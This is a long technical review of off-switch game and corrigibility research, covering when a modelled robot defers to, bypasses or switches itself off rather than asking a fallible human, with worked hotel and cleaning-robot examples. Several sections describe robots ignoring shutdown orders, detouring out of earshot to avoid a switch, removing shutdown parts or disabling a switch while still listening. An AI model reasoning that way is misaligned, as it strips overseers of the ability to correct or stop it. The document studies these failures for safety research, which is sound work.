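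In their simulations, the incentive to defer rises with σ, but the customer's average utility is highest when σ matches the true posterior and declines beyond that. The worked example shows why. Suppose the accurate beliefs are μ = 1 and σ = 1, with β = 1. A robot with these beliefs bypasses the human and gets an average utility of 1. A robot made to believe that σ is 2 defers and gets 0.87, because the human is no more reliable than before. Underestimating σ also lowers average utility. If σ is really 2 but the robot believes it is 1, it bypasses the human and gets 1 when it could have gotten 1.21 by deferring.

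With a single possible action, the loss from exaggeration is limited. A noisily rational human is never worse than a coin toss, so when the action is good on average, deferring to her secures at least half the expected value of acting at once. With several possible actions, the loss can be much larger, because the robot has to choose which one to propose, and the human can accept or refuse it but cannot suggest a better one.

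Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss for a given incentive to defer grew with the number of actions. An extreme case shows why. The utilities of the actions are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the human is a perfect judge. A robot that has learned to ignore everything it hears about her proposes an action at random and earns 0.4 on average, however many actions there are. A robot that knows what she wants earns 0.4 with one action, 0.68 with two and 1.54 with ten. Ignoring what she wants therefore loses nothing when there is one action, but about three quarters of the attainable value when there are ten.

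"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that oversight is likely to be harder to secure as an AI's decisions become more complex. It also concludes that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

The loss from choosing badly depends on how the designer creates the extra uncertainty. If she makes the robot distrust its evidence, the options look more alike to it. If she instead widened its beliefs by the same amount for every option and left the means alone, the robot would still propose its best option and would only ask more often. Its beliefs would no longer follow from any consistent reading of the evidence, but it would avoid most of the loss that comes from having many options.

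### How far obedience and usefulness conflict

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same conflict in a game with many rounds. In each round, a noisily rational human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to comply. The robot does not know her utility function and learns about it from her orders. The paper compares this robot with one that always obeys.

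"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. To do better than the obedient robot, a robot must sometimes disobey. In simulations with ten actions, a more irrational human meant a larger eventual gain from disobedience, but the gain took longer to appear because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted.

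Milli and colleagues also considered a robot that has the wrong value of β. The best possible robot uses β to determine how much weight to give the orders relative to its prior, so a wrong β can change what it does. They compared it with a robot that ignores the prior and adopts whichever utility function makes the orders most probable. Changing β rescales that robot's estimates of all the options without changing their ranking, so its actions stay the same. It also obeys the first order if any other robot that acts on an estimate of the human's utility would.

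This is useful protection against a mistaken β, but it means that a designer cannot make such a robot more deferential by adjusting σ or β and would have to do so directly. In one method that Milli and colleagues describe, the robot obeys for a set number of rounds and only then starts using its own judgement. It loses some value early on but none in the long run, and nobody has to give it false beliefs. They advise aiming eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and making sure in the meantime that robots err on the side of obedience.

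### Choosing σ and β

For any single proposal and any finite β, a large enough σ makes the robot defer. The required value is √(2β|μ|), so it rises with how good the robot thinks its plan is. Robots propose the plans they think best, and a robot with more options will usually find one with a higher μ. A fixed σ that makes the robot defer on ordinary plans can therefore be too small for the plan it rates highest.

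Making the robot distrust the customer's estimates has another limit, because the robot still has the market research. If customers value the action at m on average, with a standard deviation of s, a robot that completely distrusts her estimates has μ = m and σ = s, and it defers only if s² is greater than 2β|m|. Nearly everybody wants children to arrive safely at preschool, so a car that disregarded its passenger's views would be just as sure of that and would still withhold the switch.

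The designer could instead adjust the other parameter, by having the robot assume a lower β than the true one. This doesn't change how the robot ranks its options, so in the game with many actions it should lose less value than ignoring evidence would. When Filan asked whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate people's reliability, Hadfield-Menell was unsure. He pointed out that overestimating it leads the robot to hand control to somebody who may make a serious mistake.

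In the worked example, the two errors are similar in size. If the true β is 1 and the robot assumes 0, it defers and loses 0.13. If the true β is 0 and the robot assumes 1, it bypasses the human and loses 0.08. These figures assume the robot's beliefs about U are accurate. If they are not, the two errors are no longer comparable. Suppose the action is really worth −10 but the robot is confident that it is good. If the human's β is 1, the robot loses 10 by bypassing her but less than 0.001 on average by deferring, because she almost always presses the switch. A robot that may be badly wrong about U therefore risks more by underrating people than by overrating them, as long as people notice large harms.

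## A human who errs at a fixed rate

Some mistakes don't depend on the stakes. A bad phone line can turn a "yes" into a "no" whether the subject is lunch or surgery. The simplest model of such mistakes gives the human a fixed probability ε of answering wrongly, however good or bad the action is. This differs from a noisily rational human, who becomes reliable when the stakes are high. Whether the robot defers to a human with a fixed error rate depends on how ε compares with the relative sizes of G and L, the expected gain and expected loss under the robot's prior.

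### Any prior and any pattern of error

The model comes from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, by Tobias Wängberg and four colleagues. They thought the bell curve and the noisily rational human were often unnatural assumptions, and wanted a result that didn't depend on them. They also objected to the method, because game theory studies rational players and a human who presses the wrong button isn't rational.

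Their solution treats her as a rational player with a random goal. With some probability she wants what is good for her, and otherwise she wants the opposite, which they call being "anti-rational". She has only two possible replies, so a person who picks the worse one by mistake behaves just like a person who wants it.

Before the robot moves, chance settles whether the action is good or bad and whether the human will answer correctly. The robot sees neither result. If it defers, one of four things happens:

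| | She answers correctly | She answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The action is good | It goes ahead, and she gets the benefit | She stops it, and gets 0 |
| The action is bad | She stops it, and gets 0 | It goes ahead, and she suffers the harm |

Wängberg and colleagues describe the two cases on the right as games of pure conflict, in which the robot and the human want opposite things. So even a robot that works only for the human's benefit can have a reason to keep her from making a decision.

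According to the paper, the robot's choice depends on just five numbers. Three of them describe the action: the probability that it is good, its average utility if it is good and its average utility if it is bad. Together they give G and L. The other two are the human's error rates, ε₊ for good actions and ε₋ for bad ones. Deferring is then worth

(1 − ε₊) × G − ε₋ × L

because she lets through most of the good cases and a few of the bad ones. Comparing this with the alternatives gives two conditions:

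1. Bypassing her is worth G − L, so deferring is better if (1 − ε₋) × L is greater than ε₊ × G. The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the benefit she throws away.
2. Switching off is worth 0, so deferring is better if (1 − ε₊) × G is greater than ε₋ × L.

(The formulas printed in the paper contain slips. The main theorem multiplies the loss by the probability that she stops a bad action, where its own proof correctly has the probability that she approves one. The printed test for bypassing adds two quantities that can never be positive and asks whether the sum is above zero, so no robot would ever pass it.)

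The paper also overstates the result by presenting it as a complete account of how the robot behaves for any kind of irrationality. Five numbers are enough only if the human's chance of a mistake about a good action doesn't depend on how good the action is, and likewise for bad ones. The formula is therefore exact for a human with a fixed error rate, but not for the noisily rational human, who is more likely to err when a mistake does little damage. In the earlier example where μ, σ and β are all 1, she errs on about 24 per cent of good actions and 38 per cent of bad ones. Putting those averages into the formula gives a Δ of −0.21, but the true value is −0.13.

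### How much error the robot tolerates

If the human errs equally often on good and bad actions, both error rates are ε and the two conditions combine into one expression. Wängberg and colleagues do not give it, but it is a short derivation from their model:

Δ = min{G, L} − ε × (G + L)

When G is larger than L, the robot defers if ε is below L/(G + L) and otherwise bypasses the human. When L is larger than G, it defers if ε is below G/(G + L) and otherwise switches itself off. When G and L are equal, it defers if ε is below 1/2. In Russell's hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so Rob asks Alice as long as she errs less than 8/26, or about 31 per cent, of the time.

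The rule becomes simple if the action would do either good or an equal amount of harm. Suppose the robot thinks the action is more likely to do good, with probability p. It then defers if 1 − ε is greater than p, so whoever is more likely to be right makes the decision. Engineers use the same rule in "learning to defer", where an automatic classifier passes some of its cases to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) states that the optimal policy is to hand over a case when the person's chance of being correct exceeds the classifier's confidence in its best answer. A program that is 92 per cent sure of its reading of a scan should defer to a doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time. The off-switch rule also takes into account how bad each kind of mistake would be.

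Because L/(G + L) is a ratio, multiplying every utility by a thousand leaves it unchanged. High stakes therefore give the robot no additional reason to defer to this human. For a robot whose beliefs form a bell curve, the tolerated error rate depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero:

| μ/σ | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
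| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.01% |

To make the robot defer to a human who is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a designer would have to set σ to at least 0.88 times μ, the robot's mean estimate of its plan's value. If μ is a hundred times larger, σ must also be a hundred times larger. With a noisily rational human, σ would only have to be ten times larger.

If the robot favours its plan, mistaken approvals alone never lead it to bypass the human, but mistaken refusals can. Someone who approves nearly everything still stops a bad plan now and then, and the robot loses nothing by asking her. When she refuses a good plan, however, the robot loses the plan's benefit. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of a human who wrongly orders a shutdown for 10 per cent of good plans. Even if she stops every bad plan, the robot defers to her only if G is less than ten times L. A cover that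 prevents accidental presses of the button would therefore also weaken the robot's reason to disable it.

### Misleading signals

Neth used a fixed error rate to show how little human error it takes for an AI to stop deferring. In his version of the hotel example, Rob thinks the utility of the booking could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so he is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. The booking is worth 45 on average if she would like it and −5 if she would not, so G is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and L is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

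If Alice never errs, asking her is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40, so Rob asks, but he gains only 0.5 by doing so. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time (0.5/41), he books without asking.

Rob can ignore Alice even when it thinks her refusal is probably correct. Suppose she errs 2 per cent of the time and refuses a booking. Rob then puts the probability that she dislikes the booking at 84 per cent. It would still rather book, because an unwanted booking loses 5 on average, while missing one she would have liked loses 45. Even after her refusal, the booking is worth about 2.8 to Rob.

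Neth lists several ways an answer can misrepresent what a person wants. Rob may mishear it, or Alice may be lying, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceiving herself about what she likes. A better microphone would fix only the mishearing, so an error rate above 1.2 per cent seems plausible. Rob will stop asking at any error rate above zero if its prior is confident enough.

One solution would be to build a robot that assumes people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts that this is wise or always feasible. Many tasks require an accurate understanding of human psychology, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. A robot that assumed deception was impossible would play badly, and people would probably not use it for important work.

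*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that the robot would learn the wrong lessons from people's mistakes. In Russell's version of the hotel example, if Alice errs 10 per cent of the time, about 7 per cent of her approvals are for bookings she would dislike. A robot that assumed she was infallible would treat each of these mistaken approvals as proof that she likes the hotel, and would base its later plans on that belief.

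The post also argues that people make more mistakes when they judge long and complicated plans. So even if the error rate does not depend on the stakes, it may still rise with complexity. Asking people to approve only short, simple steps would keep the rate low but require many questions. A designer who measured ε only on simple requests would overestimate how reliably people judge a hundred-step plan.

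### Tuning the prior with a small chance of catastrophe

The designer can also raise the tolerated error rate through the prior. Rob defers so reluctantly in Neth's example because it has so little to lose, and a rare disaster can increase L a great deal without much affecting G. Suppose the designer makes Rob believe that there is a 1 per cent chance of the booking turning out catastrophically, and leaves the other 99 per cent of its beliefs as they were. The effect depends on how bad the catastrophe is:

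| Utility of the 1% catastrophe | G | L | Mean of U | Tolerated error rate | What Rob does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 1.2% | Books without asking |
| −1,000 | 40.1 | 10.5 | 29.6 | 21% | Books without asking |
| −3,960 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 0 | 50% | Is indifferent between booking and switching off |
| −10,000 | 40.1 | 100.5 | −60.4 | 29% | Switches itself off |
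| −100,000 | 40.1 | 1,000.5 | −960.4 | 4% | Switches itself off |

A catastrophe of −1,000 makes Rob willing to ask somebody who is wrong one time in five. At −3,960 the mean of U is zero, and Rob will ask anybody who does better than chance. If the catastrophe is even worse, the tolerated error rate falls again. The mean is then negative, so Rob would never book without approval, but it may refuse to let Alice decide because she could approve a catastrophe by mistake.

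The robot will never bypass the human, however unreliable she is, if its prior is set so that every action has a mean utility of zero or less until somebody approves it. Switching itself off is then always at least as good as acting without approval.

Believing in a catastrophe can make Rob too cautious. Suppose there is no catastrophe and Neth's original figures are correct, so that booking outright is worth 40. If Rob believes in a catastrophe of −10,000 and Alice errs 10 per cent of the time, Rob asks her and earns 36.4 on average, a modest loss. If she errs 30 per cent of the time, Rob switches itself off and earns nothing, although asking her would have earned 28.2 on average.

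All of this assumes that Alice would recognise the catastrophe as often as she recognises an ordinary bad booking. If she would never notice it, asking her wouldn't prevent it, so a possible catastrophe of −1,000 gives Rob no more reason to defer, and the tolerated error rate goes back to 1.2 per cent. To make a robot defer, a designer therefore has to give it a prior that includes catastrophes the human can recognise and prevent. A catastrophe of −10,000 that Alice could not see would still stop Rob from booking on its own, but only because Rob would never book at all.

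Evidence also weakens the effect quickly. Suppose the catastrophe is −10,000 and Alice errs 10 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Rob repeatedly considers the same booking, learns only from her answers, and does not plan for later occasions. At first it asks. If she approves, the probability of a catastrophe drops from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent and the mean of U rises from −60 to +32. Rob now tolerates an error rate of up to 22 per cent, so it asks again. If she approves a second time, the tolerated rate drops to 3 per cent, which is below Alice's 10 per cent, so on the third occasion Rob books without asking.

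Making the catastrophe worse cannot keep Rob asking for longer. Each approval multiplies the ratio of G to L by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if Alice errs 10 per cent of the time. Rob asks only while the ratio is between 1/9 and 9. If it starts in that range, two approvals take it above 9. If it starts lower, Rob switches itself off without asking and never receives an approval. Under these assumptions, no prior would make Rob ask a third time after two approvals.

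Alice would probably want that for hotel bookings. The designer's difficulty is with new plans, where two approvals of something else should not count for much. Whether they do depends on how the prior connects one plan with another, and attaching a catastrophe to a single booking doesn't specify that connection.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that is cautious about what is new. The agent considers many models of how the world might work, and the designer sets its level of pessimism. At 95 per cent, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability just exceeds 95 per cent, then chooses the plan that does best in the worst case among them. It can also ask a mentor to choose the next action. The better the mentor might do compared with the agent's own worst case, the more likely it is to ask.

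Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent asking the mentor falls to zero over time, while the agent comes to do at least as well as the mentor. The agent remains cautious even as it asks less often. For a given class of events, the designer can set the level of pessimism so that, with a probability as high as desired, the agent never causes an event in that class unless the mentor has caused it first.

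This is a stronger kind of protection than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, but it has limits. The true environment must be among the models the agent considers, and the calculations are intractable in general. Too much pessimism can also make an agent useless. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which always planning for the worst did more harm than good. Because the agent itself decides when to consult the mentor, the result does not show that the agent would leave an off switch alone.

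### Listening without deferring

When Rob defers, it commits to following Alice's answer. It could instead listen to the answer and then decide for itself. Neth shows that deferring can be worth less than listening once answers can be misleading. If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 39.7 and listening is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. This is consistent with Good's theorem, by which Rob should never expect to lose by hearing free evidence, since deferring also takes away the option of booking after a refusal.

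If Alice never errs, it makes no difference whether her answer takes effect automatically, because Rob would do as she says anyway. If she is unreliable, Rob avoids asking when her answer takes effect automatically; otherwise Rob has no reason to avoid asking, but ignores a "no". Neth calls the remaining incentive to listen "cold comfort".

The incentive may be even weaker. In this example Rob expects neither to gain nor to lose by listening to Alice, so a delay of even a few seconds would make it skip the question. It has a reason to ask only if her answer could change what it does.

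Suppose Rob could also book a plain room, worth 20 whatever Alice's tastes. If she approves the expensive hotel, Rob books it. If she refuses, the hotel is worth only 2.8, so Rob books the plain room instead. Using her answer this way is worth 42, compared with 40 for booking the hotel regardless of her answer and 39.7 for obeying her answer. Rob would therefore do best to listen to Alice but disable her ability to switch it off. When she refuses the hotel, Rob books the plain room even though she told it to do nothing.

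### Whether a prior is easier to specify than a reward

The off-switch game is appealing partly because it seems to spare designers the very hard task of writing a correct reward function. If the robot always deferred, people could stop it whenever it misjudged what they wanted. But when their answers can be misleading, the robot's prior determines whether it defers, and Neth argues that a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard to specify as a correct reward. Clark similarly describes deference as "hostage" to the robot's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches the facts.

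The comparison seems a little too pessimistic. Rob can defer without an accurate picture of Alice's tastes, since its prior only has to keep both L/(G + L) and G/(G + L) above her error rate. A designer who knows little about hotels can do this crudely by adding a catastrophe that is neither too mild nor too severe. It is much harder to find a prior that makes the robot ask about dangerous plans without also making it ask about pillows or refuse to do anything. Such a prior has to distinguish dangerous plans from harmless ones, which is a large part of what a correct reward function would have to do. Neth's point therefore holds for a robot meant to be useful as well as safe.

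A natural reply is that Rob's behaviour is no failure, because a robot should not always defer to an unreliable person. An anonymous referee raised this point with Neth. The same lesson follows from the example of the toddler in the driverless car and from Milli and colleagues' work on obedience.

Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally given its beliefs. An outside observer may even approve if those beliefs are reasonable, but the same reasoning can look terrible if Rob has a strange prior, and Rob cannot tell from the inside whether its prior is strange. Milli and colleagues likewise warn that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret" when the robot's models are wrong.

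Neth illustrates the danger with an example from Russell's book, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is confident that people would accept the plan but thinks they might give a misleading answer, so it goes ahead without asking. Multiplying the utilities in the hotel example by a million would suit such a plan better, but Rob would still stop asking at an error rate of 1.2 per cent.

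Another referee's comment was that robots might still defer in nearly every case. Neth replies that a single exception could do irreversible damage, and that misleading signals are too common to assume exceptions would be rare. He thinks attempts to prove that an AI will be beneficial face a dilemma. Proofs that rely on strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, give interesting guarantees that may not apply to real machines, while proofs that rely on weak assumptions apply to more machines but guarantee little.

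The threshold formula gives another reason not to be reassured by a high overall rate of deference, which is that the exceptions are not random. At any given error rate below 50 per cent, Rob acts without asking on the plans for which L/(G + L) is below that rate. These are the plans whose potential loss seems smallest to Rob relative to their potential gain. If Rob's prior understates some danger, the plans that carry that danger are therefore more likely to be among them.

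## A robot whose prior or reward function contains an error

Even an overconfident Rob gives some weight to the possibility that Alice would dislike the hotel, so she could make it defer again by answering more carefully. But a programming error can remove the bad cases from a robot's beliefs altogether, which makes the expected loss L equal to 0. The incentive to defer to a human with error rate ε, min{G, L} − ε × (G + L), then becomes −ε × G. This is negative for every ε above zero, however uncertain the robot is.

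### A plus sign in place of a minus

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through several small games in which this happens. The games are abstract, but a cleaning robot can illustrate them. The robot can clean the floor with soap, which is worth 1, or with a strong solvent, which is worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ is 1 if somebody in the house is allergic to the solvent and 0 otherwise. Only the human knows θ, but the robot correctly believes the two values are equally likely. The human tells the robot which product to use, and it decides whether to obey.

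The designer writes the formula correctly in 90 per cent of cases. In the rest, the formula has a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot values the solvent at 2 + 52θ. The robot does not account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

| | Nobody is allergic (θ = 0) | Somebody is allergic (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1 | 1 |
| Solvent, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Solvent, according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

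The faulty robot rates the solvent above soap in both cases, so it uses the solvent whatever the human orders. A faulty robot and an allergy coincide 5 per cent of the time, at a loss of 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases cannot make up for this. If the human gives the best possible orders, the game is worth −1.05 to her, compared with 1.5 if the robot were certain to be free of errors.

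Carey then adds an off switch. The robot must first fetch the solvent, and the human can order it to shut down before it starts cleaning. Shutting down is worth 0. The robot still decides whether to obey, and the faulty robot values cleaning at either 2 or 54, so it ignores the order and cleans. The game is still worth −1.05.

Carey's robot assumes that the human gives the best order at least 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one at random. According to the faulty formula, shutting down is never best, so the robot interprets an order to shut down as one of the human's rare random picks. Repeating the order doesn't help. A random pick is equally likely whether or not anybody is allergic, so the robot learns nothing about θ from it.

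Once it has fetched the solvent, the faulty robot has a G of 28 and an L of 0, so its incentive to defer is −28ε. This is negative if there is any chance of human error. With no chance of error it is 0, because the robot would then be certain that she would never use the switch. If she used it anyway, the robot would have to update on an event it had given a probability of zero, and the ordinary rules of probability do not settle what it should believe next.

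More reward uncertainty does not help either. The faulty robot and the correct one are equally uncertain about the solvent, with a standard deviation of 26, but their beliefs are centered on different values. If the designer widened the faulty robot's prior so that θ could be as high as 10, the robot would only conclude that the solvent might be worth 522.

Suppose the faulty robot also allowed for a further case in which the solvent was worth −50, and thought the human ordered a shutdown by mistake half a per cent of the time. Giving that case a probability of about 0.3 per cent would be enough to make the robot obey. The small chance of catastrophe that made Rob more willing to ask about the hotel would therefore also protect against this bug, as long as the designer correctly gave the catastrophe a negative value.

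An error in the prior can cause the same harm as an error in the formula. A robot with the correct formula that was certain nobody was allergic would value the solvent at exactly 2 and would also treat an order to shut down as a mistake. But a prior that gives the truth too low a probability is much easier to correct. With the same half a per cent of mistaken orders, this robot would obey if it gave an allergy a chance of one in 5,000. The serious errors give the truth no probability, because no amount of evidence can then change the robot's belief.

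### Taking the decision away from the robot

The simplest remedy is to hard-code the switch, so that the robot always shuts down when the human tells it to and otherwise uses its own judgement. In Carey's example, the human can then order the robot to use soap, and order it to shut down if it fetches the solvent anyway. The correct robot uses soap, which is worth 1, and the faulty one shuts down, which is worth 0. The game is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

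She can do better still by letting the robot use the solvent when nobody is allergic. This raises the value to 1.45, close to the 1.5 she would get from a robot guaranteed to have no errors.

Some of this depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the sign error occurred in fewer than about 6 per cent of robots, the game would have a positive value even without a working switch. But a hard-coded switch always adds value, equal to 25 times the probability of the error, which is 2.5 at Carey's 10 per cent and 0.25 at 1 per cent.

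The error becomes a problem when the robot finds another route. Suppose it can fetch the solvent through the garage, where it can't hear the human. The faulty robot believes she would stop it only by mistake. Since it values the solvent at 28 on average and puts the chance of a mistake below 1 per cent, it expects to lose less than 0.28 from her mistakes. It loses nothing by taking the detour, so it goes through the garage to avoid even that small loss.

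The correct robot would take the route past the human even if she had already told it to use the solvent, because her order might have been a mistake that would lead to a loss of 50. The benefit of giving her a second chance to stop it outweighs the risk that she stops it by mistake. Only the robot that needs to be stopped avoids the switch, although both robots have the same hard-coded switch, prior over θ and beliefs about human error.

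Carey tries two repairs, both of which change the robot's reward. The first gives it a reward of 100 for shutting down. The faulty robot then goes to where it can be shut down, but so does the correct one, and neither cleans the floor.

The second is a simple version of Armstrong's utility indifference, which compensates the robot for being stopped. Whether this works depends on the detour through the garage. If the detour lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, the robot goes past the human and she can stop it. If the detour raises the reward by 0.01, the robot takes it and she can't. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the switch's parts or computing power.

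| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does if somebody is allergic | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | Uses the solvent | −1.05 |
| A switch that the robot can ignore | Ignores the order and uses the solvent | −1.05 |
| A hard-coded switch | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, with a free detour | Takes the detour and uses the solvent | −1.05 |
| Detour, and 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as the correct robot does | 0 |
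| Compensation, and a detour that costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Compensation, and a detour that earns 0.01 | Takes the detour and uses the solvent | −1.05 |

(Carey shows only that the losing games have a negative value. The figure of −1.05 assumes that the human gives the best possible orders, and 0.9 assumes the simple orders described above.)

The last two rows differ by 0.02 in the robot's reward but by almost 2 in what the human gets. Carey points out that the detour could also represent a robot removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, or building a helper that has no switch. Each condition for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues had proposed fails in at least one of the games.

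A more careful designer could set the compensation so that the robot was exactly indifferent between being shut down and avoiding it. But then nothing in the robot's goals determines which it does. The designer could tell the robot to follow the human whenever it is indifferent, but it would be indifferent whenever it had the option of shutting down, so it would obey the human in all those situations. Carey thinks this defeats the purpose of giving the robot any autonomy, and leaves the problem unsolved.

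### A real sign error, and a possible repair

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a real sign error, made by a team at OpenAI while training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the term that keeps the model close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening. The paper calls this "maximally bad output". The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

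As in Carey's game, people gave the correct feedback and the system used it the wrong way round, so more ratings would not have helped. The team suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories, which would have let any rater stop the training. Such a mechanism is a hard-coded switch. The episode shows that such bugs occur, but the model was not trying to avoid a switch, so it is not evidence that a system with such a bug would go through the garage.

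One way to guard against a badly written reward function is to have the robot doubt it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan (2021) the example of a robot whose designer tests it in a park with dirt paths, grass and pots of gold. The company then sends it to every American state, including Hawaii, where it encounters lava. The designer never thought about lava, so whatever her function implies about it is weak evidence of what she wants, and the robot should be unsure and plan cautiously.

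This would help the cleaning robot if nobody in the test homes had been allergic. The tests would have given no evidence about the allergy term, so the robot should assign some probability to the solvent being harmful. It would not help if the bug were in the program that computes the robot's uncertainty.

The method also requires the designer to specify a reference point. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely because the candidate reward functions differed by arbitrary constants, which mattered more than the rewards did in the worst-case comparison. To fix this, he had to choose a point on which all the candidates agreed, and that choice determined what the robot did when it was unsure.

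### Features the robot does not know about

A robot's model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Milli and colleagues studied this in their game of repeated orders, where each option has features, such as price or distance, and the human's utility is a weighted sum of them. The robot sees the features and learns the weights from her orders. If it has the right features, its obedience falls as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. This is harmless because its estimate of the weights approaches the truth.

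A robot can form a false estimate of its owner's preferences if it doesn't know about some of the features she cares about. Suppose a shopping robot knows only about price and distance, and it can go to a cheap shop nearby, an expensive one far away, or one exactly halfway between them in both price and distance. The owner sends it to the middle shop because that is the only one that keeps nuts away from the bread. No weights on price and distance rank the middle shop strictly first, so a robot that acts on its estimate of her weights will not go there. It has to treat her order as a mistake, just as Carey's faulty robot does with an order to shut down.

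In the simulations, the human's utility depended on ten features, and Milli and colleagues varied the number that the robot considered from one to twenty. The robot adopted whichever feature weights made the human's orders most probable. A robot with too few features was less obedient than one with the right model, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with too many features was more obedient than one with the right model, but it still eventually reached the largest possible advantage over the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

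Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot missing enough features may disobey its first order and can end up "confidently wrong", while a robot with surplus features eventually rules them out as noise. He therefore thought a robot should calculate whether to defer if its designers have probably identified everything that matters, as they may have for a self-driving car. If they are much less sure that they have, it should simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

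For a designer who wants to tune the prior, adding features is better than increasing σ for a single action. Extra features give the robot more possible explanations for an unexpected order, so it is slower to conclude that the human has made a mistake. However, people also have to give it more information before it becomes useful. The simulations added surplus features only to robots that already had all the relevant ones. A shopping robot that lacked a feature for nuts would still lack it after being given one for the colour of each shop's door.

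### A test for a bad model, and how it can fail

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is bad. The test relies on a property of robots that adopt the most probable weights. If such a robot has the right features, it should agree with almost any single order considered in isolation, because some set of weights will nearly always make that order the best one.

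1. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations.
2. For each order, it checks whether the weights it would infer from that order would have led it to choose the same action.
3. If the answer is almost always yes, it starts using its own judgement. If not, it concludes that features are probably missing and goes on obeying.

In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with the right features did no worse. If its owner kept sending it to middle shops, the shopping robot would fail the test and go on following her orders. Milli and colleagues do not know of a similarly simple test for the theoretically best robot, which also takes its prior into account and may reject a sensible first order.

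Carey replies with an example of a robot that passes the test but should fail it. In each round the human chooses between a better action and a worse one. The robot's software treats the two as one action, and whenever the robot decides to perform that action, it performs the worse one. Suppose the cleaning robot's software treats using soap and using solvent as the same action, "clean the floor", and the robot always uses solvent when it decides to clean. The human orders soap ten times. The robot records ten orders to clean the floor, agrees with all of them, and concludes that its model is accurate. After the trial period it uses solvent every time, and the losses can grow without limit.

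If the better action is shutting down, and the robot confuses it with something else, the robot could pass the test and then permanently ignore orders to shut down. The test compares the human's orders with the robot's predictions, but only after the robot has translated both into its own categories. The test can therefore detect that the robot's model of her preferences is missing something, but not that the robot has misunderstood her orders.

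### What a shutdown button is for

Carey accepts that the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply if the prior and the reward function contain no errors, but says that they do not cover the faulty robot because its beliefs about the reward are wrong and will not converge on the truth. The two sides disagree about what people can expect from a shutdown button. Carey argues that its purpose is to work when every other safeguard has failed, for example when an AI is already ignoring its operators, so a button that works only if the rest of the system is correct does not serve that purpose.

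To rely on uncertainty instead, designers would need an AI that was uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible goals is intractable, so they would have to use approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and let the AI learn the right things in every future situation where its goals might diverge from people's. Carey writes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers can manage all this.

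In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a co-author defends the approach. He says that any method can fail if it is implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. As far as he knows, the inventors of CIRL never thought it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. In his view, assistance games aim to get the most value for the human, while corrigibility aims to avoid ever doing the wrong thing, even with a wrong model. He thinks real systems need some of both, and that nobody has a good theory of how to combine them.

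He also accepts that the danger is real. An AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream will not change its mind when you ask for chocolate, because it may decide that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes. Another commenter argues that this kind of error matters more than human irrationality does, since a robot can cope with an irrational person if it knows exactly how she is irrational. The post's lead author replies that it seems impossible to eliminate errors in the robot's model of people, and so prefers systems that can tolerate them. (Whether a robot can learn that model by watching people is a separate question.)

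Later work has not removed the assumption. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* assumes that the robot and the human both know the correct prior, though it notes that this is unlikely in real applications. In 2023, Carey and Everitt still listed an inaccurate prior as one reason a CIRL agent may ignore instructions, and they knew of no algorithm that gave an agent reason to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

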